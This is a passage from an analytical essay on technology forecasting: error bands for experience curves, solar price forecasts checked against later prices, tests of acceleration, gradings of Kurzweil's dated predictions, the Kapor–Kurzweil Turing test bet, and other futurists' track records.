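[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) · A − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

which raises it from 15 to 27 and widens the band to a factor of 5.1. The chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does today rises from about 5% to about 11%.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (share of today's cost) | 95% band without correction | 95% band with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | Factor of 2.2 either way | Factor of 2.8 |
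| 10 | 37% | Factor of 3.4 | Factor of 5.1 |
| 20 | 14% | Factor of 7.3 | Factor of 15 |

If the corrected model is right, a forecaster who uses the narrower ten-year band as a 95% interval will be right only about 87% of the time. The forecaster would be moderately overconfident and would never notice it by watching one technology.

The example also shows that data on one technology provide little evidence about acceleration. The cost would have to drop by about 20% a year for a decade, twice its earlier rate, to fall below even the narrower band. If the decline sped up from 10% to 13% a year, the change would be indistinguishable from ordinary shocks.

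Fast-moving technologies are also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year with a volatility of 0.24, while milk costs fell by 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02. Forecasts for computing, the usual example in arguments about acceleration, therefore need some of the widest error bands.

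### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law, the exponential, close behind. A formula based on the current year's output alone did worse at short horizons, and one that combined current output with cumulative production did worse at long ones. Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final ranking. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

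Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of Wright's law and Moore's law. Their Wright's law forecasts used the true production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster would have, but still did only slightly better than the Moore's law forecasts.

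Cumulative production usually grows smoothly and exponentially, so it provides almost the same information as the date when forecasting costs. If it grows at a rate r while costs change at a rate μ, Wright's law holds automatically with an exponent ω = μ/r. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated μ at −0.121 and r at 0.318, which gives an ω of −0.38 and a cost reduction of 23% per doubling of cumulative production. Yearly production can be erratic, but adding up all past output smooths it. By their formula, if yearly output grows by 10% with a volatility of 20%, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 4.5%.

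Moore's law and Wright's law will give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) calculates that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 by Moore's law, and $12 to $15 by Wright's law with slower deployment.

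Under Wright's law, steady exponential progress would require exponentially growing production, much as Moore's law for transistors has depended on a growing number of researchers. A government could also speed up progress by buying more of a product. The data don't establish that production drives progress, because cause can run the other way. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, which produces the same curve.

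Applying Wright's law also requires deciding whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, finds that different reasonable choices lead to very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Manufacturers have built 100 units, only one of them of a new design, and then build 31 more of the new one. If only the new design's production counts, it has doubled five times, from 1 unit to 32, and the design's cost falls by 67%. If production of all designs counts, the total has grown from 100 to 131 and the new design's cost falls by 8%.

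### Solar forecasts and later prices

Several published forecasts of solar module prices are now old enough to check. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would keep falling by roughly 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The table applies their formula to two years that have since passed, with prices per watt in 2013 dollars.

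| Year | Median forecast | 95% band | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | $0.23 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 | About $0.07 |

Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 module price at $0.26 a watt in 2020 dollars, which is at about the 36th percentile of the forecast. The 2025 figure is rougher. Chinese factories were exporting standard modules that year for around $0.10 a watt in current dollars, which would put the outcome near the 7th percentile. But part of the drop comes from a change of measure, because the 2013 figure was an average selling price and the 2025 figure was an export price in an oversupplied market.

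Both prices fall inside the band, but the top of the 2023 band is 17 times its bottom, and two readings from one series are hardly separate tests. Evidence for the forecast's calibration has to come from the other technologies. As for acceleration, the 2013 and 2023 figures imply a decline of about 12% a year, which is faster than the forecast but equal to the average rate that Baumgärtner and Farmer find for modules since 1990. Lafond and colleagues had also used about 12% in their forecast to 2025.

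In 2013, Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems, using data that ended in 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges showed the typical error, not a 95% band. The forecast began with a sudden drop because they extended a fitted trend line instead of starting from the latest price, which treated the high prices of the late 2000s as temporary. They put the cost for large plants at about two-thirds of the cost for home systems, so 6 cents corresponds to 4 cents for a large plant. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the 2020 world average for new large plants at 5.7 cents, which was above the central forecast but within the range.

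Extrapolating production worked much less well. Farmer and Lafond noted that, if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error estimates for this figure and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. In 2025 solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar will not reach 20% by 2027. Anyone who had put that production forecast into Wright's law would have expected cheaper modules than the law gives with actual production.

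Still, simple curves have often done better than experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues in which forecasts from experience curves (Wright's law) were more accurate than expert judgment on the cost of energy technologies. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. Experts have also been too optimistic, and for several decades their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

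### Whether the rates themselves rise

All these forecasts assume a constant rate of improvement, and they work fairly well. That supports the weakest claim about acceleration, that growth is exponential, for many technologies. The forecasts can also be used to test the stronger claim that the rate itself rises. If it usually did, they would tend to be too pessimistic, and more so at longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of their series were long enough to test this.

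The forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, as expected if the drift stays constant. If the drift had been changing quickly, the older data would have been misleading.

A slow rise in the rate of improvement could still go undetected in any one series. On the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computing, the growth rate increases by only about a fifth in 16 years. A similar increase would take a technology from improving by 10% a year to improving by 12%, but with a volatility of 0.15, the standard error of a 16-year average is about four percentage points. Detecting such slow acceleration requires either data on many technologies or a very long series.

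In 2011, Nagy and colleagues used long data series to argue that six measures of information technology did not follow a constant exponential. They fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter λ. The curve is exponential when λ is zero, and its doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year when λ is negative. A λ of −0.1 would shorten the doubling time by about seven years in a century. All six estimates of λ were significantly below zero.

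Those results can be true even if no single technology's rate of improvement ever rose. The six series contain only records, the best performance anyone had reached by each date, and they span machines from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Suppose an old technology improves by 10% a year, and a new one starts out a hundred times worse but improves by 40% a year. The new one takes the lead after about 19 years, and the doubling time of the record drops from 7.3 years to 2.1. The record accelerates even though each technology improves at a constant rate. With any number of such technologies, the record's growth rate can never fall.

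This would reconcile the 2011 result with the constant rates that Farmer and Lafond found within technologies, and it resembles Kurzweil's picture of one method taking over from another. Growth stays exponential if a new technology improves at the same rate as the one it replaces, but the growth rate rises again only if the new technology improves faster. Such a technology may not exist.

Nagy and colleagues warned that their curves only described past data and might not predict anything. Their 2013 contest compared six formulas, none of them a hyperbola or a double exponential, so it did not test whether an accelerating curve would have forecast better than a constant rate. They also derived their curves theoretically from the time needed to complete the last of many requirements for an invention. But the derivation can give accelerating, exponential or slowing progress, depending on the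 parameter λ, so it provides no independent reason to expect acceleration.

### Clock speed and the choice of measure

Processor clock speed shows how suddenly exponential growth can end. A commenter in *Is technological change accelerating?* wrote in 2010 that, according to *The Singularity Is Near*, clock speeds should have passed 11 gigahertz in 2009 (the comment has "11Mhz", an obvious slip). The fastest ordinary desktop processors at the time ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, about the same as in 2004. Faster chips would have produced more heat than computers could easily remove. By 2024 the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. At the pace since 2004, clock speed would take almost 30 years to double.

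Farmer and Lafond's method would have given the stall in clock speed some probability, though it would not have predicted it. If clock speed had doubled every two and a half years for 20 years, with the volatility typical of technologies that improve at that rate, the corrected formula would give a chance of about one in sixty that speeds would be no higher ten years later. Roughly one such stall among 53 technologies would therefore be normal. This failed forecast is strong evidence that a trend line needs an uncertainty band, and modest evidence against exponential trends in general.

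Clock speed was one of several quantities that people had called Moore's law. In 2002 the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi criticized this loose usage in "The Lives and Death of Moore's Law". He argued that the law lacked a proper empirical basis and that people who invoked it treated technical progress as if it happened by itself. Kurzweil replied with an essay on whether exponential growth was an illusion, defending the claim of long-run growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, and Tuomi then answered him.

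Tuomi's complaint about looseness matters a great deal when scoring a forecast. Moore first used a doubling time of one year (growth by a factor of about a million over 20 years) and then two years (about a thousand), and a popular version for computing speed uses 18 months (about ten thousand). A forecaster who says only that Moore's law will continue can point to whichever of these comes closest. Moore's revision was also a slowdown, since it lengthened the doubling time.

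Kurzweil's argument is stronger on a narrower point. A series can be exponential even if people misquote its doubling time, and in the hindcasts the costs of transistors and memory chips fell roughly exponentially over nearly four decades. This supports exponential growth in particular measures, but not a rising growth rate.

### Which technologies get into the data

Some popular writers have applied the exponential trend to technology as a whole. Rieber quotes *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, as claiming that "technical progress" in general is "improving exponentially". The databases used in the hindcasts cannot support this claim, because nobody chose the technologies in them to be representative of all technologies.

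The 2013 comparison included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. An invention that never sold well, or that lost to a rival after a few years, would not have such data. Bubble memory, a form of computer storage that several chip makers backed in the 1970s, lost to hard disks and ordinary memory chips in the 1980s and appears in neither set of hindcasts. Lafond and colleagues took their data from published studies of experience curves, and they think the sample is probably strongly biased because researchers would naturally have looked for products with falling costs.

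Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not improved by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, as well as crude oil and gasoline. The filter was applied to each complete series, including the years used to test the hindcasts, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Removing them makes the method look more reliable than it would have been in use. Some of the 13 series were short or noisy, though, so those technologies may have improved without passing the filter.

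The results stayed the same when half of the 53 technologies were discarded at random, so a few unusual products did not produce them. This test cannot detect a bias that all 53 share, just as averaging many milestone lists cannot remove a habit common to all the list makers.

The hindcast errors also depend on the period covered. Many of the chemical series come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock, which sharply raised the cost of raw materials for plastics and synthetic fibres. If those series had run another ten years, the hindcasts would have included some much larger errors.

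Flat costs are common outside improving technologies. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about as much today as it did in 1890, and Farmer and his collaborators found that the prices of more than a hundred minerals had each changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. A product that contains an improving technology can also stop getting cheaper if its other costs don't fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become.

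The error bands deserve some trust for a technology that already has a long record of falling costs, such as solar modules, because the other survivors in the data are a reasonable comparison group. Selection is a bigger problem for a new technology with three good years behind it, because the right comparison group would include all the others that once had three good years, and most of those never entered a database.

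## Kurzweil's dated predictions graded

A published book of forecasts avoids the selection problem of the cost databases, because nobody can remove the failures later. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made many unqualified predictions about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those years have passed. He puts his own accuracy for 2009 at 86%. Other people who have graded his predictions give figures from 7% to about 50%.

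### Two panels of volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the two largest gradings. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) covered the predictions for 2009, which he split into 172 statements. He recruited nine volunteers, who took the statements in random order and marked each one they reached as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer finished the whole list, and together they made 531 judgements, about three per statement.

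*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes two further rules. A statement still counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers also had to ask whether the statement would have helped someone in 1999 plan ahead, a harder test than whether it looked impressive in 2009.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. He asked volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic changed how people worked and studied. Of the 46 volunteers, 34 sent in a total of 3,078 grades, and 24 of those 34 graded every statement.

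| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

For 2009 the volunteers were almost evenly split, with about 43% of judgements on the true side and 46% on the false side. (Armstrong gives 42% for the true side, the sum of the rounded figures.) For 2019 the false side led by 67% to 24%. Before looking at the 2019 results, one reader predicted in writing that 35% to 45% of the judgements would be "false". That was a good deal worse than the 2009 result, but the actual share was higher still.

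A separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia graded the 2009 predictions more harshly, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and his co-authors give this result less weight because the group's grading was neither blinded nor randomised.

The 2019 volunteers agreed with one another moderately well. If the five grades run from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly, and 2 if half the graders chose each extreme. The volunteers agreed perfectly on five statements, all of which they called false. These were about virtual reality or remote presence, such as phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images into the eyes. They disagreed most about the claim that computation is everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer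 "is rarely an issue". Grades for that claim depend on how the grader interprets "everywhere" and "rarely", and perhaps on which students the grader had in mind.

The programmer Dan Luu, whose 7% figure is the lowest, objects that a percentage of votes is not a percentage of predictions. When he averaged the 2019 grades for each statement, only three of the 105 averages (about 3%) rounded to "true". He is right about the distinction, but averaging pulls the grades towards the middle. If 25 graders call a statement true and four call it false, its average is 1.55, which rounds to "weakly true". Similarly, only 32 of the averages (30%) rounded to "false", although 52% of the votes were for "false".

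Luu also complains that volunteers could skip statements. This is a serious weakness in the 2009 data, which has three judgements per statement, but a small one in the 2019 data, where more than four-fifths of the judgements came from people who graded the entire list.

### From 86% down to 7%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. In an earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he graded 89 of 108 predictions as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94% combined. The same chapters yield 108, 147 or 172 predictions, depending on how they are divided.

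Luu's 7% is four correct predictions out of 59. Counting three doubtful entries as correct would make it seven out of 62. He used a list on Wikipedia because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86% figure. The list combines predictions from several books for dates from 1985 to 2019, so the two percentages describe different sets of predictions. Luu and Kurzweil also disagree about predictions that appear in both sets.

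| Prediction | Kurzweil's defence | Luu's verdict on the matching entry |
|---|---|---|
| People commonly have personal computers in their clothing and jewelry | People pin iPods to their blouses, and hearing aids contain computers | False, because computers the size of books existed but the entry also required rings and pins |
| Displays project images directly onto the eyes | He wrote only that they would exist, and some army units used them | False, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999 |
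| Telephones translate speech | Several phone apps were on sale by December 2009 | False, because the results were hopeless in 2010 and still poor in 2022 |

Kurzweil's defence of the first prediction depends on a broad meaning of "personal computer". He says it is wrong to apply today's marketing categories to a forecast from the 1990s, when every portable computer was heavy and carried under one arm. That is reasonable, but counting a hearing aid as a personal computer is generous, and few readers in 1999 would have pictured an iPod worn on a lapel.

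In the other two cases, the dispute is about how widespread a technology has to be to count as common. The 1999 book predicted that translating telephones would be commonly used for many pairs of languages, and Kurzweil's evidence shows that a few products had reached the market. He also defends a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used, on the grounds that most image sensors had stacked circuits by then. But he cites analysts who expected chips made with a newer stacking method to reach only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a technology "common" once it is commercially available, whatever its price.

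Sentences with several parts cause a different problem, because the score depends on how they are divided. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list has these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The prediction therefore scores 50%, even though its only interesting part failed. Luu's list puts intelligent roads and driverless cars in one entry, which scores zero.

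Scores can depend heavily on how graders treat predictions with several parts. Suppose every prediction has two parts, and each part independently has a 50% chance of being right. A grader who demands both parts will report 25%, one who grades the parts separately will report 50%, and one who accepts any true part will report 75%. A similar gap appeared when Armstrong and a reader each graded the same ten randomly chosen predictions. Armstrong found five at least partly true, but the reader accepted only one or two, mainly because he required every part to be right. This surprised Armstrong, who had thought he was being too strict.

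Luu is too strict in places. He rejects the prediction for 2019 that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use, because it requires both. Genetic algorithms never became important, but neural nets did, which few people expected in 1999.

Kurzweil's remaining argument is that he specified his predictions by decade, so a technology that arrives a few years late is "essentially correct". A tolerance of several years is very generous for a forecast made only ten years ahead, and Armstrong's volunteers had already allowed two extra years.

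These differences in leniency don't account for Kurzweil's 86%. Even if every 2009 judgement except a plain "false" counted as a success, including "weakly false" and "cannot decide", the volunteers' figure would be only 68%. Kurzweil judged 2% of his predictions wrong, while a third of the volunteers' judgements were flatly "false". He and the volunteers must have disagreed about what his sentences meant or about the state of the world in 2009. Kurzweil fairly complains about critics who list a few of his misses and ignore the rest, but Armstrong's volunteers graded from a complete list in random order.

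### A good record with a poor grader

Armstrong and colleagues call a 42% success rate impressive for ten-year predictions that were often quite specific. They contrast it with Kurzweil's own claims of 102 successes out of 108 and 127 out of 147, and infer that he does not make good use of feedback. They conclude that his accuracy is good but his self-calibration is poor, meaning that his assessment of his record differs greatly from other people's. They advise readers to trust his model of exponential progress in computing more than his personal judgement.

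The criticism of Kurzweil's self-grading is well supported. He found three errors where independent graders found dozens. Finding so few gave him little reason to change his method, and he has kept using it.

The praise is harder to assess because nobody knows how many of the 172 statements a well-informed reader would have accepted in 1999. One of Armstrong's readers remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions they agreed with. A few dozen such copies would provide a baseline, although agreeing with a good prediction is easier than coming up with it.

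Some of the statements were also nearly certain to come true. The volunteers gave their top grade for 2019 to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. The runner-up was the much more impressive prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. But the statement most often graded "cannot decide" was that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, and a commenter pointed out that anatomists had known this for centuries.

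Luu finds that most of Kurzweil's correct predictions in the sample were safe and most of his bold ones failed. The correct ones included that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse, and that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants, whose numbers had been rising slowly and steadily since before 1999. Neither prediction needs a law of accelerating returns, so counting them in an overall hit rate doesn't show skill at bold forecasting.

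For the same reason, the hit rate is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's growth model than Armstrong and his co-authors suggest. They reject the law of accelerating returns as a general theory. They argue that a law governing evolution and history would have to hold even if an asteroid had delayed the evolution of life or the Black Death had been worse, which they find hard to believe. They think the exponential trends in computing would have survived most such changes, and they read the 42% hit rate as support for those trends. But many of the statements were about schools, warfare or the arts, and could have come true or failed at almost any rate of progress in computing.

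### Hardware, software and what people wanted

A common view is that Kurzweil was right about hardware and wrong about what people would do with it. This closely matches the reader's informal tally from 2008, which scored him high on pure technology and low on society and the economy, but it fits his predictions for 2019 less well.

Kurzweil expected about $4,000 (in 1999 dollars) to buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second in 2019, his estimate for a human brain. By a figure he gave in 2024, the same sum (about $7,300 in 2023 dollars) bought roughly one quadrillion on the latest hardware in 2023, a twentieth of the forecast. As with his fitted curve, the gap may come from what he counts as a calculation. He also expected carbon nanotube lattices to be a prevalent form of computing circuitry by 2019, and electronic memory to have fully replaced spinning disks. Those predictions were wrong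 however calculations are counted, since chips are still silicon and data centres still buy hard disks.

Opinion on Kurzweil's software predictions has reversed. Readers in 2008 blamed his misses on software, above all speech recognition. In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* concluded that he had overestimated the changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Real-time captions, translation apps and reliable speech recognition had all become usable in the previous few years. The commenter added that nobody in 1999 could have foreseen this just by extrapolating from the translation and speech systems of the time.

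Kurzweil's predictions about interfaces were his least accurate. For 2019 he expected people to see virtual worlds through glasses and contact lenses and to touch them in a "fully convincing" environment. Nobody has managed to build a fully convincing tactile environment, so the common explanation, lack of adoption, can't account for the five unanimous misses.

The best evidence that Kurzweil misjudged adoption comes from the pandemic. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place at a distance. Both predictions were false in 2019 and true a year later, though the technology had barely changed. People could have held meetings and classes online for about ten years before the pandemic but preferred not to, and most schools went back to the classroom when they could.

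Kurzweil has postponed his forecast for life expectancy. In his 2001 essay he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year annually and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a slip of 18 years in 15 years. In March 2026 RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) repeated the 86% figure and quoted him as saying that people would solve the problem of ageing in the next five to ten years. In 1999 he had also expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, when it was about 79 in the United States.

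Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate for quantities that already had a long trend, except for clock speed, and least accurate for particular devices and treatments, including some that people would have wanted.

### How late were the late hits?

Several predictions that missed their deadlines have since come true or nearly come true. The arrival dates below are judgement calls, and another grader could move most of them by two years.

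| Prediction | Predicted for | Plausible arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars carry passengers | 2009 | 2020 | 11 years |
| People commonly use telephones that translate speech | 2009 | About 2018 | 9 years |
| Computers produce their own art and music | 2019 | 2022 for pictures, 2024 for songs | 3 to 5 years |
| People form close relationships with artificial personalities | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years |
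| Talking to a computer is much like talking to a person | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years |

Even these are only partial successes. The first driverless taxis ran on city streets, while Kurzweil had expected driverless cars mainly on highways, with intelligent roads to guide them. He also expected speech and gestures to replace the keyboard, but people still type most of their questions to chatbots.

After the 2019 results came out, readers discussed two simple corrections to Kurzweil's dates, either adding ten years or doubling the time he allowed. One reader gave the first a 15% probability of being right and the second 25%. The 2019 predictions should mostly be true by 2029 under the first correction and by 2039 under the second. Armstrong doubted that any such constant would turn up.

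So far he seems to be right. Counting from 1999, the late hits from the 2009 list took about twice as long as Kurzweil expected, while those from the 2019 list took only 15% to 25% longer. His target dates were ten years apart, but all five predictions came true within about six years of one another. This is probably because they all depended on the rapid improvement of neural networks after 2012, which makes them closer to one late success than to five.

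An average delay taken from this table would also be too short, because it leaves out predictions that haven't come true, such as the convincing tactile environment, the nanotube computers and the life expectancy of 100. If three out of ten predictions came true four years late and the other seven were still false seven years after their date, the average delay for the three would be four years. The average for all ten would already be more than six years, and it would rise every year that any of the seven remained false.

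Most of his predictions are also of a kind that stays true once it has become true, so unless civilisation goes backwards his score can only improve. A claim about acceleration has to get the timing right, and his timing errors nearly all point the same way. If he had judged the speed of change correctly, about as many things should have arrived early as late. Early arrivals are rare. The best known is the defeat of the world chess champion, which Kurzweil says he predicted for 1998 in his first book and which happened in 1997. (Luu gives the date in the same book as 2000.)

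### Why there is no calibration score

None of these gradings measures Kurzweil's calibration, because he gave no probabilities, and any estimate of it depends heavily on how confident we assume he was. Excluding undecidable cases, the volunteers judged about 48% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true. He would have been almost perfectly calibrated if he had given each one a 50% chance (a Brier score of 0.25), but badly overconfident if he had given each one 90% (a score of 0.43). For the 2019 predictions, the share was about 26%, and the same two assumptions give scores of 0.25 and 0.60.

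Kurzweil's tone suggests high confidence, but he wrote the chapters as descriptions by someone living in the future, a format that leaves out words like "probably". The 86% figure doesn't show how confident he was in 1999 either, because it is his own later judgment of the outcomes, and he might have expected a much lower figure at the time.

### 2029, 2045 and the bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's two most famous forecasts, human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, are still open. His 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both dates, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by them.

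Kurzweil first named 2029 as the year for human-level AI in 1999. He recalls, in remarks quoted by RIA Novosti, that Stanford then held a conference of about 1,000 people to discuss the forecast, and that they thought human-level AI would come but would take 100 years. If that is accurate, their forecast provides a baseline that his other predictions lack. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, his forecast would be off by six years and theirs by more than sixty.

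The reasoning behind the date has proved less accurate. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the software to come from studying the brain, with scanning resolution doubling every year and working models of the brain following soon after. The AI systems that now hold human-like conversations came instead from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. If the date proves correct, he will have been right about the need for computing power but mostly wrong about the method.

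Nobody has proposed a test that could decide the 2045 forecast. The predicted increase in human intelligence also varies, from a billionfold in some accounts to a millionfold in the interview that Mediafax quotes, and there is no unit in which to measure either. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always 20 years away. The comparison fits Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing much better than his 2045 date, which has stayed fixed and so was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now.

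A bet gives the 2029 forecast a proper resolution criterion. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and people and try to tell which is which. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets demanding rules, under which three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three volunteers.

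Shorter tests are much easier to pass than two hours with a judge who is looking for mistakes. In 2014 the organisers of a public contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. Accepting the result would have helped his side of the bet, so his scepticism counts in his favour as a judge of such claims. In 2025 researchers in San Diego found that people in five-minute text conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

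The bet was still open in the spring of 2026. Forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil, though by different margins. In October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test before 2030 under the bet's terms (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). On the same site, the median date for a machine to pass a long Turing test with informed, hostile judges was May 2029, which makes the chance of a pass before 2030 not much better than even. Either the forecasters thought the bet's test was considerably easier, or the two groups disagreed.

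The bet reveals little about how confident Kurzweil was. Because the stakes were equal, it shows only that he thought his chance of winning was above 50% and that Kapor thought it was below. If Kurzweil had staked three dollars against Kapor's one, it would have shown that he put his chance above 75%.

Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more cautious, giving him a 60% chance in July 2025 on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Bets on him pay out only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner. Someone could expect machines to be capable of passing in 2029 and still bet against him, because somebody first has to organise the test and find judges willing to spend eight hours each on interviews.

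## Other futurists and technology forecasts for comparison

Kurzweil's scores are hard to judge without a comparison group. A 42% success rate would be dismal for next-day weather forecasts but might be excellent for specific predictions made ten years ahead.

Luu graded Kurzweil along with other futurists to find out which methods of prediction had worked. He needed to choose forecasters without selecting them for their results, and their predictions had to be old enough to check. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and left out people without gradable predictions, such as Stephen Hawking, whose forecasts were mostly about the distant future.

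He read everyone's predictions as strictly and literally as he had read Kurzweil's, so near misses counted as wrong. He skipped statements that something "may" happen, since no event could prove them false. Everyone on the list did badly, so he added some forecasters whom he remembered as accurate, including Steve Yegge and Bryan Caplan.

| Forecaster | Predictions graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
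| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | 59 entries from a Wikipedia list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions about computing (2004) | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 public bets, by his own count | 100% |

Three others on the Wikipedia list, Buckminster Fuller, Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill, scored about zero on their few predictions whose dates had passed. O'Neill had expected many space colonies by around 2010. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler wrote too vaguely for a percentage score.

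The samples are small. Kaku's 3% is half a point out of about 17, and it would double if Luu gave full credit instead of half for one prediction. Someone with a true success rate of 20% would get one or none of 17 predictions right about 12% of the time, so the order of the three futurists in the table means little.

The poor forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas, often acceleration, to every subject, including those they knew only superficially. In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler argued that technology feeds on itself and cited the rise in human travel speeds from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. Airliners today fly about as fast as they did when the book came out. Dixon was right that phone lines would get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. Pessimists did no better in Luu's quick look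 at them. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "1970s and 1980s".

The accurate forecasters knew their fields in detail and criticised their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought readers had graded him too generously. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which became public through a court case. He could not score them because their predictions had no dates, but they correctly predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system.

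Luu acknowledges that he chose the experts because of their results and the futurists without regard to theirs, so this evidence about method is only suggestive. Yegge also looked mostly five to ten years ahead, in his own industry. Some well-informed people still forecast poorly. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer saw no chance that the iPhone would win significant market share, and Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book.

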